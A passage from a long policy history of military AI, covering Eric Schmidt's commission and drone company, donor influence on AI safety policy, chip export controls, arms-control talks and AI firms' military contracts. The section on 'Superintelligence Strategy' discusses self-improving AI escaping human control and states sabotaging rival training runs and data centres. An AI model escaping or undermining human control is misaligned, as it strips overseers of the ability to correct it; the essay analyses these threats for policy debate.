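The commission's share of the credit is harder to work out. By its own account, it was asking the government to affirm existing policy, which already required the president's explicit authorisation. Britain and France had joined the United States in a similar promise earlier in 2022. Researchers outside government, including Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, had written about the danger before the commission reported, and Horowitz had joined the Pentagon by the time the review came out. The commission probably helped by offering specific wording to officials who already agreed with it, but that wording is unlikely to have appeared only because of Schmidt.

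The promise also doesn't change any weapon, and nobody can check whether it is kept. The commissioners knew this but argued that the promise could still help, because a country that trusts its rivals not to automate their launch systems has less reason to automate its own.

This reasoning seems at odds with their case against a ban on autonomous weapons, in which a main objection was that compliance could not be checked. The two positions are compatible only because of a difference the commission did not discuss at length. The nuclear promise required no sacrifice from the United States, since no president wanted to hand over the launch decision, but a ban on autonomous weapons would have made it give up weapons it wanted. Verification matters much more when a country has something to lose by being the only one to comply. The commissioners thought autonomous weapons would be useful, so the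 lack of inspectors was probably not their decisive objection to a ban.

### What Congress enacted

The commission produced five reports before it dissolved on 1 October 2021. According to ExecutiveGov, the commission said that Congress had put more than 19 of its recommendations into the defence act for fiscal year 2021 and was considering others for the following year.

The act for 2021 made the head of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center report directly to the deputy secretary and let him buy up to $75 million of AI a year himself. It also added a modest restraint by requiring the Pentagon to assess whether it could ensure that the AI it bought had been developed ethically and responsibly.

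In CNAS's *FY2022 National Defense Authorization Act* (2021), researchers at the Center for a New American Security commented on the next year's defence law. They found that it included several of the commission's ideas: new money for AI, careers for digital specialists, a recruiting officer for digital talent, and a pilot programme for buying technology faster. Congress also asked how the Pentagon could put autonomy software into major weapons, with an emphasis on safety. The law left out a proposed academy to train digital staff for government, and the researchers wanted it to provide more money for AI research infrastructure.

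Section 247 of the FY2022 National Defense Authorization Act could have helped restraint and speed equally. It required the defence secretary to report to Congress every year for two years on each of the commission's recommendations to his department (ETO AGORA, *FY2022 NDAA, Section 247*). He could reject any of them if he gave his reasons, and for those he accepted he had to give a timeline and the resources needed.

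| Recommendation | What followed | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| State that only people authorise nuclear use | Posture Review of 2022; Biden–Xi statement of 2024 | Restraint, mostly confirming existing policy |
| Discuss AI and crises with Russia and China | The dialogue with Russia stopped after the 2022 invasion of Ukraine; US and Chinese officials discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024 | Restraint, with little to show so far |
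| Find ways to verify limits on AI weapons | No treaty yet for such methods to verify | Restraint, if it ever works |
| Give the Pentagon's AI centre more authority | Defence act for 2021 | Speed |
| Recruit and train digital specialists | Partly in the defence act for 2022 | Mostly speed, though testers need these skills too |
| Buy technology faster | Pilot programme in the defence act for 2022 | Speed |

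Congress mostly enacted measures that helped the Pentagon adopt AI, while the clearest restraints ended up in statements that a later president could drop. This is partly because defence acts usually deal with hiring and funding rather than agreements with China. But Congress can legislate on weapons, as the Senate committee tried to do in June 2026, and the commission had given it no draft limits to enact. Davis Wright Tremaine (2021), a law firm that summarised the report for clients, listed military readiness and managing the risks of autonomous weapons as a single item, but the laws that followed did much more for readiness than for managing those risks.

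The Pentagon would probably have adopted AI quickly anyway. It requested $1.8 billion for AI in fiscal year 2024, well short of what the commission had wanted for research alone, so the report did not set off a surge in spending. The huge requests for autonomous weapons came later, after Ukraine had shown what cheap drones could do.

### Investments and closed meetings

CNBC reported in October 2022 that Schmidt and entities connected to him made more than 50 investments in AI companies while he chaired NSCAI. One of the first, about five months after his appointment, was in Beacon, a start-up that uses AI to manage freight. The New York Times had reported in 2020 that he had invested in more than half a dozen defence start-ups. He had left the board of Alphabet, Google's parent company, in 2019, but in 2020 he still owned more than $5 billion of its shares.

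CNBC found no sign that Schmidt had broken any rule, and his spokesperson said he had complied with all of them. Congress had wanted advisers from the industry, who were bound to have money in it. But Walter Shaub, a former director of the US Office of Government Ethics, told CNBC that Schmidt's investments were a conflict of interest, legal but wrong. In December 2022 Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to ask Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin how his department had protected itself against conflicts of interest in Schmidt's advisory work.

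Every recommendation seems to have a plausible explanation other than Schmidt's investments. Matheny, who had no fortune in AI, signed the same report, as did academics and former officials. Robert Work had favoured AI weapons long before. Washington was so worried about China that a commission whose members owned no shares might well have asked for more spending too. The choice of members probably mattered more than any one member's investments. Congress filled the commission with people from technology companies, research and national security, and included nobody from the groups campaigning for a ban.

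Public disclosure would still have helped. Commissioners did not have to publish their holdings, so outsiders who read the commission's recommendation to spend billions on AI could not look up what Schmidt, its chairman, stood to gain.

For its first year or so, the commission also met behind closed doors and resisted requests for its records. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, sued it in September 2019. That December, Judge Trevor McFadden ruled that the Freedom of Information Act applied to the commission. The government then argued that a body subject to that act could not also be subject to the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which requires open meetings. McFadden rejected this argument in June 2020, and the commission began to hold public meetings and publish its papers. By then it had sent Congress an interim report and a first set of recommendations.

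EPIC had to sue, but its victory is a rare example of an outsider forcing some openness on military AI policy. Opening the meetings still did not reveal the participants' investments.

### A think tank with the same chairman

The commission closed at the beginning of October 2021, and within weeks Schmidt announced the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a nonprofit with much the same purpose. Ylli Bajraktari, who had been the commission's executive director, became its president. Its board members included Work and Mac Thornberry, the former congressman who had put Schmidt on the commission. Schmidt chairs SCSP, and his and his wife's philanthropic fund provided the money. He modelled it on a 1950s project that Henry Kissinger directed and the Rockefeller family paid for. Companies also sponsor SCSP's yearly AI exhibition in Washington, where defence contractors and AI laboratories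 show their products to officials.

SCSP can do little unless it persuades others, and think tanks funded by rich people are common in Washington. But Schmidt remained chair and kept the senior staff, and he no longer had to hold meetings in public, because the laws that EPIC had used against the commission do not apply to a private nonprofit.

In 2023 SCSP, which Schmidt chaired, published a defence strategy called Offset-X, which urged the United States to build its forces around networks and teams of people and machines. That year he was also setting up a company to make and sell drones. The strategy may well be right, and most defence analysts who had watched Ukraine were writing something similar, but Schmidt's business interest is still relevant to anyone weighing its advice about drones.

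### The drone company

Schmidt visited Ukraine in September 2022. He later told Stanford students that seeing Russian tanks destroy apartment buildings had driven him crazy, and that he was now a licensed arms dealer. He and Sebastian Thrun, who had led Google's early work on self-driving cars, set up White Stork to use AI in drones and make them cheaper. The company has since gone by the names Project Eagle and Swift Beat and is now Perennial Autonomy. The Insider's *General AI* (2026) calls it a key player in the spread of AI along the Ukrainian front.

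In July 2025 the company agreed to make hundreds of thousands of drones for Ukraine that year, giving priority to interceptors. President Zelensky's office said the company would supply them at cost. If so, Schmidt made no profit on those sales, though combat experience in Ukraine has helped the company sell elsewhere.

Perennial's American business grew out of Russian drone flights into Poland and Romania in late 2025. The US Army wanted something cheaper than missiles to shoot such drones down. According to the Army's account, *G‑TEAD Delivers Rapid Counter‑Drone Capability to NATO's Eastern Flank* (Hepburn, 2026), a purchasing office called the Global Tactical Edge Acquisition Directorate watched a demonstration of Perennial's Merops interceptor and bought 50 systems. Within 48 hours of the demonstration, the office had also arranged to borrow about $6 million of equipment, including Perennial's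 Hornet and Bumblebee drones, under a bailment agreement.

The war with Iran made this a much larger business. Army Secretary Dan Driscoll told Congress that the service had bought 13,000 Merops interceptors within about eight days of the war's start, according to Army Times (2026). At roughly $15,000 each, the price DefenseScoop reports, they would have cost about $195 million. By mid-April the United States had shipped 10,000 of them to the Middle East, where they protected American troops from Iranian Shahed drones (Altman, *Cheap Interceptor Drones Proven In Ukraine Protected U.S. Troops Against Iranian Shaheds*, 2026). A contract worth up to $500 million followed, covering all three drones. In the summer Marines trained with the company's drones for reconnaissance and attack (Singsit, *US Marines test Perennial Autonomy drones for recon and attack*, 2026).

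Perennial also did well in a Pentagon competition for $300 million in drone contracts. Most of the competing start-ups failed to build aircraft without Chinese parts, according to The Information's *Drone Startups Backed By Eric Schmidt and the Trump Family*, and the winners included companies backed by Schmidt and by the president's family.

By October Merops had become a programme of record, which gives it an established place in the Army's plans and budgets. The process took 142 days (Newdick, 2026). The purchasing office aims to get equipment to soldiers within 180 days of inviting proposals, and it considers only products that have at least worked as prototypes in realistic conditions (Breaking Defense, 2026).

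Schmidt spent years telling the Pentagon to buy technology faster, and his company now benefits from that faster buying. Nothing in the record suggests that the Army favoured him. It had an urgent problem, and Merops had already worked in Ukraine. It is less clear whether the Army tested Merops as thoroughly as his commission would have wanted. Shooting down real Shaheds is a harder test than most weapons face before the Army buys them, but it reveals less about rare errors, such as an interceptor chasing a friendly aircraft, unless someone records them and publishes the results. When DefenseScoop asked how the equipment had performed in the Middle East, the company declined to say.

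### Who decides to strike

The three drones do different jobs, and a person's part in each is different too.

| Drone | Use | What the software does | Who picks the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merops | Shooting down attack drones | Can close in on the target by itself, even when jamming cuts the link | The crew launches it at a drone that sensors have found |
| Bumblebee | Reconnaissance, short-range attack and interception | Can fly the last part of an attack by itself | A pilot, using the drone's camera |
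| Hornet | One-way attack at up to about 200 km | "AI-enabled", which could mean several things | Depends on how its users set it up |

C. J. Chivers gave the best public description of an attack by one of these drones in The New York Times at the end of 2025. A Ukrainian pilot and his navigator flew a Bumblebee towards a building they believed a Russian drone team was using. They compared the picture with a map and agreed it was the right building. The pilot locked on and flicked a switch, and the drone flew the rest of the way alone. It lost contact with them as it descended, but this did not affect the attack.

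Under the Pentagon's directive, this is a semi-autonomous weapon, because a person chose the individual target. It also fits the commission's recommendation, since a person authorised the attack and the machine completed it. But the pilot could not have called off the attack after losing the link. This loss of control is small when the flight lasts a few seconds, and is similar to that of firing a shell.

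Merops is easier to justify because it attacks machines with nobody aboard, and because a crew that hesitates may let a bomb through. Under the directive's exemption for base defence, a Merops crew guarding an American base could probably let software choose even the target without a senior review. The main dangers to people would be falling debris and a small aeroplane being mistaken for a Shahed.

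Hornet is harder to classify. It carries about 5 kg of explosives and costs around $5,000, according to Udinmwen (2026) in *Inside Ukraine’s most disruptive deep strike battlefield weapon*. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Pentagon Awards $500M to Perennial Autonomy for Counter-Drone Interceptors Proven in Ukraine* describes it as an AI-enabled strike drone fired from a pneumatic launcher. If an operator selects a particular truck through its camera, Hornet is semi-autonomous. If the operator sends it to search a road for any military truck, it is an autonomous weapon and would normally need the senior review. The same aircraft could do either, and phrases such as "next generation autonomy", in UAS Vision's *Perennial Autonomy Gets $500 Million Pentagon Contract for Advanced C-UAS Systems*, do not specify which.

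The difference matters on long flights. At an assumed speed of 120 km/h, Hornet would take an hour and forty minutes to fly 200 km. A fuel depot will still be there when it arrives, but a convoy may have left and a bus may have stopped in its place. Schmidt's commission wanted more frequent human authorisation for long flights like this, where the situation can change before the drone arrives. Perennial could meet the commission's standard by publishing how long Hornet may fly without contact and what it does when it cannot find the target.

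Schmidt's best-known warnings, and the deterrence proposal he helped to write in 2025, concern AI that can improve itself. A drone that homes in on a truck cannot do that, so none of this contradicts them. It does affect his promise that people will keep "meaningful" control of weapons, because he can now define "meaningful" by what his company builds.

### The case for arming Ukraine

The strongest evidence in Schmidt's favour is Russia's drone attacks on Ukrainian cities, which happen almost every night. A Merops interceptor that stops one drone may save the people in an apartment block, and it rarely endangers anyone else. The case that a product reduces civilian harm is more straightforward for Merops than for any other in this history.

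The Merops interceptor may also make defence affordable. A Patriot missile costs about $4 million, as much as some 270 Merops interceptors. Estimates of a Shahed drone's cost vary, but at $35,000 the defender spends less than the attacker if two interceptors are enough to stop each drone, and more if it takes three. The physicists' old objection to missile defence, that an attacker could simply build more missiles, may no longer hold against slow, cheap drones.

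Ukraine's own companies also make interceptors, some of which sell for a fraction of the price of Merops, so the country did not depend on Schmidt alone. Without his company, Ukraine would have had fewer interceptors when it needed all it could get, so he probably saved lives there, but others would have made up some of the shortfall. He may have mattered more in the United States, where the Army needed thousands of interceptors at once and Perennial had a working product and a factory.

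The defence of cities doesn't justify Hornet in the same way, since Hornet is meant to hit targets far behind the front. Ukraine can reply that it is fighting an invasion, and that destroying fuel and ammunition in the Russian rear protects its people as surely as shooting down a Shahed. That is a good argument for supplying Ukraine, but it leaves open what happens to the weapon afterwards. A long-range attack drone for $5,000 is close to what the signers of the 2015 open letter feared, and Russia has probably had many chances to examine fallen Hornets. The commission had also worried about captured weapons, and wanted designers to build in features that stop unauthorised people from using or reprogramming them.

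The drones are already used outside the war that justified them, and American forces in the Middle East are using all three. In January 2026 a Pentagon task force ordered $5.2 million worth of Bumblebees. Hepburn writes that, according to the Army, they were for the mission on the United States' southern border.

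## How donors and company heads shaped the AI safety agenda, 2019–2026

Schmidt paid for his own think tank, but the largest funders of work on the dangers of AI were the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. They gave mainly on the advice of Open Philanthropy, which became Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Several researchers from a centre the couple funded later wrote technology policy in the White House. That policy dealt mostly with China's access to chips and the dangers of civilian models, and it left Western armed forces largely to regulate themselves.

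### Grants and fellowships

In its best-known grant in this field, Open Philanthropy gave Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) $55 million over the center's first five years, according to the funder's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*. Two more grants followed in 2021. Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, lists the larger one in *Center for Security and Emerging Technology — General Support (August 2021)*. CSET says it grew to more than 50 full-time staff, who had written more than 120 reports.

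Jason Matheny, CSET's first director, later became president of RAND, a research organisation that has worked for the Pentagon since the 1940s. In October 2023 RAND received a gift to spend at Matheny's discretion, according to Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives*.

| Recipient | Date | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| CSET | January 2019 | $55 million over five years |
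| CSET | January 2021 | $8 million |
| CSET | August 2021 | $38.9 million over three years |
| RAND | October 2023 | $10.5 million |
| Horizon Institute for Public Service | At its start | $2.9 million |

The smallest grant in the table, $2.9 million to the Horizon Institute, may have bought the most direct access. It was the institute's first funding, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. The institute trains fellows who know AI or biotechnology and helps them find posts for a year or two. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* lists Senate offices, congressional committees, the Defense Department and RAND among the places they go. The office gets an expert whose salary somebody else pays. Choosing which experts to train affects the advice the office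 hears, even if the donor never tells a fellow what to write.

Politico reported on the fellows in October 2023. Lazzaro (2023), summarising the story for Fortune, wrote that Open Philanthropy was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows and "covertly wielding influence across Washington". Open Philanthropy spokesman Mike Levine replied that Horizon was a separate organisation and that the foundation had no say in choosing, training or placing its fellows. The New American's *Big Money AI Tech Network Has Tentacles Throughout Washington* reports his answer and a complaint from the AI researcher Deborah Raji, who thought the network wanted the government to license advanced AI because only a few large companies, some of them in the network, could meet the conditions.

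Open Philanthropy lists its grants on its website, so "covertly" is too strong, though a citizen reading a senator's bill would have had trouble finding out who paid the staff member who worked on it. The foundation's ties to AI companies are a better reason for concern. It gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the foundation, is married to Anthropic's president. Moskovitz also owned a stake in Anthropic, which he transferred to his charity in 2025 to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. The stake was worth about $500 million by then, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy*. The transfer ended his personal financial interest, but the charity could still gain from Anthropic's success.

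RAND's work on President Biden's executive order of October 2023 is the clearest case of funded experts helping to write a rule. The order required developers of the most powerful models to report their training runs and safety tests to the government. A critical letter published by the Senate Commerce Committee cited a Politico report that RAND staff had supplied "substantial" written drafts. The letter also noted that the order contained all six recommendations that a senior RAND official had made to Congress. A RAND spokesperson said the organisation had offered initial recommendations for some provisions. DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023) includes another answer, that RAND exists to do research and share it. Officials may have asked RAND because they already agreed with it, but few outsiders get to draft the text of an order. Trump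 revoked the order on his first day back in office.

### Letters, testimony and private meetings

Company heads needed fellows less because officials would meet them in person. In March 2023, Musk signed an open letter asking laboratories to pause work on the most powerful models for six months. In early May, Altman and Amodei met Vice President Kamala Harris at the White House, and later that month they and Hassabis met the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak. Altman told a Senate committee that the United States should create an agency to license advanced models. In July, Amodei warned senators that within two or three years AI might help people make biological weapons. In September, more than 60 senators heard from Musk, Altman, Schmidt and others in a session closed to the press.

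These men did not all want the same thing, and campaigners and academics also attended the September meeting. But a senator who heard them all would have come away thinking mainly about future models, terrorists using chatbots, and China. That autumn, the executive order and Britain's first AI summit both focused on the most capable models, with much less attention to the targeting software that armed forces were already using.

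### The chip controls of October 2022

Critics of this network often cite the export controls that the Biden administration imposed on 7 October 2022, which restricted sales to China of high-performance AI chips and the machines for making them. Officials would deny licences by default. The American socialist magazine *Jacobin* blamed "longtermists", who give great moral weight to the distant future. Its article *Longtermists Are Pushing a New Cold War With China* (2023) accused them of quietly pressing the White House for years to be more aggressive towards China. A second article, *Effective Altruists Are Stoking Tensions With China* (2024), said the controls gave "every indication of being carefully directed" by CSET.

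At the think tank CSET, Ben Buchanan, Tarun Chhabra and Saif Khan co-wrote reports urging the United States and its allies to restrict exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Matheny recommended controls on the equipment to a House committee in 2020. Schmidt's commission, where Chris McGuire led research, recommended export controls in 2021. By the end of that year, all five men had joined the Biden administration. Former officials told The Wire China for *Walling Off China* (2025) that Chhabra was a key architect of the policy, and Gregory Allen of CSIS called CSET and the commission the two most influential institutions outside government on the subject.

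Much of the policy also came from the first Trump administration. In 2019 it banned unlicensed sales of American technology to the Chinese company Huawei, but suppliers could avoid the ban by shipping from outside the United States. In 2020 it extended the rule to goods made abroad with American technology, which let it stop a Taiwanese factory from selling chips to Huawei. McGuire credits Trump's officials with showing that the government had the legal tools to do this.

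Biden's senior staff also wanted controls. During the presidential transition, they told the new arrivals to start work on chipmaking equipment, and his national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, backed them. Biden asked for narrow rules on chips, but his general instruction on technological competition with China was to "go for the jugular". After the speaker of the House visited Taiwan in August 2022, China fired missiles around the island, and officials felt they had to act sooner. They also went further than Schmidt's commission, which had wanted the United States to stay at least two generations ahead in chips. Sullivan said that September that a lead of "a couple of generations" was no longer enough.

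The experts probably affected the design of the controls. They knew which machines China could not replace, and they extended the plan from equipment to the AI chips themselves, which surprised even specialists. Without these experts, Biden would probably still have imposed some controls, but later and perhaps with more gaps. The controls are harder to attribute to Moskovitz's money. Matheny had run the intelligence agencies' research organisation before CSET existed, and McGuire came from a commission that Congress had paid for. Buchanan said that in government he had followed the ethics rules and answered only to Biden and senior White House staff. No critic has produced a request from Open Philanthropy for the controls.

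Like the physicists' black boxes, the export controls suited a government that already wanted something similar, and they lasted only as long as the government wanted them. In August 2025 Trump let Nvidia sell China a weaker AI chip that his own administration had banned, in return for 15 per cent of the revenue.

The effect on military risk is mixed. One purpose was to slow China's development of military AI, which a professor in Tokyo told The Wire China was Japan's main reason for joining. But China responded by restricting exports of minerals that American industry needs, and each side now has more reason to distrust the other.

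### What the civilian rules leave out

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 does not apply to systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a ministry or a private company runs them. A company that sells the same model to banks and to an army must still follow the rules for the civilian product, but a version it builds only for the army is exempt. If a police force later takes over a military system, the Act applies to that use.

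European governments were mainly responsible for making this exemption so broad. The European Commission's first draft, in 2021, already excluded purely military systems. The member states added an exclusion for national security, which the European Parliament had left out of its own version. Investigate Europe, a group of journalists who obtained records of the negotiations, reported in 2025 that France had pushed hardest. Human rights groups objected that a government could avoid the Act's limits on surveillance by calling the surveillance a security matter. According to the Act's preamble, public international law is the better framework for lethal force. However, international law has no equivalent of the Act's inspectors and fines.

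In May 2024 the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 members, adopted a treaty on AI that excludes national defence entirely. The organisation's 1949 founding statute already put defence outside its remit, so no company had to lobby for the exclusion. Governments may also exempt activities that protect national security if those activities respect international law and human rights.

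Biden's executive order left military and intelligence uses to a separate memorandum, which appeared a year later with a framework that barred some uses, such as removing people from decisions to launch nuclear weapons. At Britain's AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, 28 countries signed a declaration about risks from advanced models, including cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. The declaration did not discuss armed forces. At the Paris summit in February 2025, about two dozen countries, but not the United States or China, signed a separate declaration on human control of weapons.

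Governments asked for these exemptions and would have wanted them whatever Moskovitz's grantees or the heads of AI companies had said. But the companies had little reason to complain, since the exemptions spared their military products. The donors' work also covered the military, and CSET has published a good deal about how China's armed forces buy AI. This work produced better information about military AI but, in the West, few rules for it. As a result, a supplier's contract terms mattered more than they would have under a law that covered everybody.

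### The separate talks on military AI

In a Political Declaration published in February 2023, the United States called on states to test their military AI systems, train the people who use them, review weapons for legality, and keep the ability to switch off a system that doesn't behave as intended. More than 50 states have endorsed the declaration, which isn't binding and mostly repeats the Pentagon's existing rules. The first version also included a call for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the United States dropped that passage before other countries joined in November.

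The Netherlands and South Korea started another series of summits, called REAIM, on responsible military AI. About 60 countries, including the United States and China, supported a general call to action at The Hague in 2023. China declined to support a more detailed text in Seoul the following year. In February 2026, at A Coruña in Spain, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed, and the United States and China did not. Support among the countries with the most military AI has fallen as the texts have become more specific.

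The UN talks on autonomous weapons could still produce binding law, but only if every member of the weapons convention agrees. In November 2026 the convention's 128 member states met in Geneva, where Austria, Brazil, Mexico and four others led a push for a treaty. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported negotiating one or were open to it, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia said existing law was enough.

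Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, followed the changes to the draft hour by hour. At the start of the week, most states supported a plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Friday the "protocol" had become a "framework protocol", a term nobody seemed to understand, and it then became "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the draft still included negotiating "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia refused, and by 3:30 a.m. both the word "negotiate" and the prohibitions were gone.

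The states agreed instead that a group of experts would "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" in 2027 and 2028. They will decide later whether it should be binding, and either Russia or the United States can block that decision. Switzerland, which chaired the conference, called this a significant step forward. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute called it "an empty agreement". Eleven years after the institute called for a ban in its first open letter, the talks have not produced a rule that would stop any country from building an autonomous weapon.

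### Sabotage as deterrence

*Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025, is the most detailed plan from people who both warn about AI and work with the military. Schmidt wrote it with Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran Scale AI, a Pentagon supplier. They defined superintelligence as AI that is vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. They opposed a crash programme to build it, which a congressional commission on China had recommended a few months earlier.

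Their argument starts from how China would react if the United States tried to automate AI research completely, so that AI systems improved their successors much faster than human researchers could. If the United States succeeded and kept control, it might be able to disarm China. If it lost control, China might be destroyed along with everyone else. Chinese leaders would find both outcomes intolerable and would want to stop the project early. American leaders would feel the same about a Chinese project.

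"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that rival governments can already stop each other from building superintelligence. A government could start with spying, then covertly sabotage training runs, then launch cyberattacks on a data centre's power supply or cooling, and as a last resort bomb the building. Because both governments know this, neither should expect a dash for superintelligence to succeed. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. To make it more stable, the paper advises governments to say in advance what they would attack and why, put large data centres far from cities, and eventually let each other verify what the centres are doing.

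Deterrence would not work on a terrorist group with no data centre to lose, so the paper also proposes limiting the spread of dangerous AI. Governments would track advanced chips much as they track nuclear material, help companies stop thieves from stealing models, and require safeguards against uses such as making a virus.

The last part of the plan is competitiveness. Under it, the United States would make more of its own chips in case a war over Taiwan cuts off the supply, secure its supply of drones, and bring AI carefully into military command. Wang's company and Schmidt's drone maker both stood to gain from this advice. Following the whole plan would lead to more military AI, with restraint depending on both countries being afraid of each other.

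Critics have focused on the comparison with nuclear weapons. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, and retaliation comes only after it. Under MAIM, a government would have to attack first, based on a guess about what a rival's software might soon do. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND warned that such uncertainty could make a crisis less stable. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold pointed out that a government might miss a secret project or bomb a harmless one. The policy researcher Peter Wildeford doubted that sabotage would achieve much against a company that keeps copies of its models elsewhere.

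Hendrycks and his colleague Adam Khoja replied in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that deterrence has never needed perfect information or exact red lines, and that uncertainty about what will provoke an attack may make a government more cautious. They added that large data centres are hard to hide and that spies can recruit people who work in them. In their view, states will consider sabotage whatever anyone recommends, so it is safer for states to discuss it openly.

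This last point is their best, because it makes MAIM a description of what frightened governments would do anyway, rather than a proposal. It is also the plan's weakest point as a way of reducing risk, because a laboratory that is automating its research gives off no signal as clear as a nuclear test. In satellite images, its data centre looks the same as one answering customers' questions. If progress speeds up, a government would also have less time to tell the two apart.

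### China as a reason not to regulate

Technology companies were citing China to argue against regulation before they sold chatbots. When Mark Zuckerberg testified to Congress in 2018, a photographer captured his notes, which included a prepared reply that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. In 2023 Altman asked senators to create a licensing agency. But in March 2025 OpenAI cited Chinese competition when it asked the White House to protect AI companies from state laws, and two months later Altman told the Senate that requiring government approval before a release would be disastrous.

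David Sacks, a venture capitalist who served as Trump's AI adviser, brought this view into the White House. His firm has a stake in the weapons maker Anduril, and the watchdog group Revolving Door Project says he used the post to reduce federal oversight of AI. He also attacked Anthropic for opposing a ten-year ban on state AI laws and for supporting a California law that requires large developers to publish their safety protocols. According to 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*, he accused the company of trying to "backdoor" regulation through Democratic states. Jacobin's *The New Cold War Is an Alibi for Tech Elites’ Impunity* (2026) calls the story of an existential contest with China a convenient shield for the industry.

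The legal scholar Gilad Abiri gives the fullest argument against this reasoning in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025). He argues that each government drops safeguards because it fears the other will get ahead, and both end up with more dangerous AI and no lasting lead. He notes that the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank from 9 to 2 per cent in thirteen months. An advantage that lasts only a few months does not justify giving up a safety rule. Abiri also disputes that deregulation speeds up innovation, since clear rules can attract investment, and he argues that weak safeguards help terrorists and hostile states.

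His figure can also support the opposite conclusion. If the two countries are that close, the United States might lose its lead after even a short delay, and a lead of a few months could matter a lot if AI starts to improve itself quickly. How much a rule slows development therefore matters more than whether there is a race. Publishing a safety protocol takes a company very little time. A long review before every release would take more, and giving up a class of weapons that an enemy keeps could lead to deaths in a war.

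The rivalry with China is real. China's armed forces rehearsed an attack on Taiwan in 2022, and The Wire China describes growing evidence that they have bought Nvidia's chips, which Nvidia disputes. But a government can't decide which rules to drop from the rivalry alone. China has required companies to put public chatbots through security reviews since 2023, and its developers have kept up. Companies also draw conclusions from the rivalry that suit their business. Nvidia's Jensen Huang argues that America stays ahead by selling chips to China, while Amodei, whose company competes with Chinese laboratories and sells no chips, wants stricter export controls.

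### The statement on Anthropic

In 2023 Amodei, Altman and Hassabis all signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement about the risk of extinction from AI. On 18 November 2026 the centre published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". It accuses Amodei's company of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first. It also accuses the company of quietly weakening its safety pledges and of lobbying for self-serving regulation, an accusation close to one Sacks had made from the other side of the debate. Anthropic's shares went on sale the next day and raised more than $81 billion, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

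More than 1,000 people signed within a week, including Tegmark, the computer scientist Judea Pearl, leaders of the campaign to pause AI, and Guillaume Verdon, who wants to speed up AI development. The centre's complaints include Anthropic's decision in February to drop its unilateral commitments to pause (Constantin, 2026, *'Not a safe AI company'*). Hendrycks, who led the effort, became a safety adviser in 2023 to Musk's xAI, which competes with Anthropic.

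The dispute centres on the claim by AI companies' leaders that they cannot stop the race but can run it more safely than their competitors. Nate Soares isn't sure whether that is wrong, but he thinks anyone who relies on it has a duty to do everything possible to change the circumstances (So8res (2026), *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*). A few weeks earlier, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz had written that a company can be the best available option and still not be good enough (Mowshowitz (2026), *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*).

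Soares's test would also apply to a company that sells to the Pentagon because a less careful rival would otherwise make the sale. But the statement does not mention weapons or the Pentagon, and its signers would probably have disagreed about both.

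## AI companies open their models to the military, 2024–2025

At the start of 2024, OpenAI and Meta barred military uses of their AI models, Google barred work on weapons, and Anthropic's general rules allowed intelligence agencies few uses. Within thirteen months, all four companies had removed these rules or made exceptions to them. By July 2025, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Musk's xAI each held a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million.

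| Company and date | Old rule | New rule | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, January 2024 | No "military and warfare" use and no weapons development | No harm to people, for example by developing or using weapons | Clearer wording; cybersecurity work with the Pentagon |
| Anthropic, June 2024 | One usage policy for all customers | Selected agencies may use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence | Public benefits, such as early warning of an attack |
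| Meta, November 2024 | No military, warfare or espionage use of Llama | The same, with exceptions for the US government, its contractors and close allies | American models should win out over Chinese ones |
| Google, February 2025 | No AI for weapons or abusive surveillance | Human oversight, and benefits that substantially outweigh the risks | Global competition; democracies should lead |

### OpenAI, from a ban to air defence

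OpenAI dropped "military and warfare" from its list of banned uses on 10 January 2024, in an unannounced rewrite of the whole policy. According to The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024), a spokesperson, Niko Felix, first said the change was meant to make the policy easier to read, and described "Don't harm others" as a broad principle that people could easily grasp. He later added that OpenAI wanted to take on some national security work, including cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. In a statement that Verdict printed, the company said it had not been clear whether the old ban allowed such projects.

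That complaint about the old wording is fair, but an exception for defensive cybersecurity would have resolved it. The ban was also awkward for OpenAI's business. Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion in the company and resold its software, was a major defence contractor. US military personnel already seemed to be using custom versions of ChatGPT to speed up paperwork, and in 2023 OpenAI had declined to say whether it would enforce the ban.

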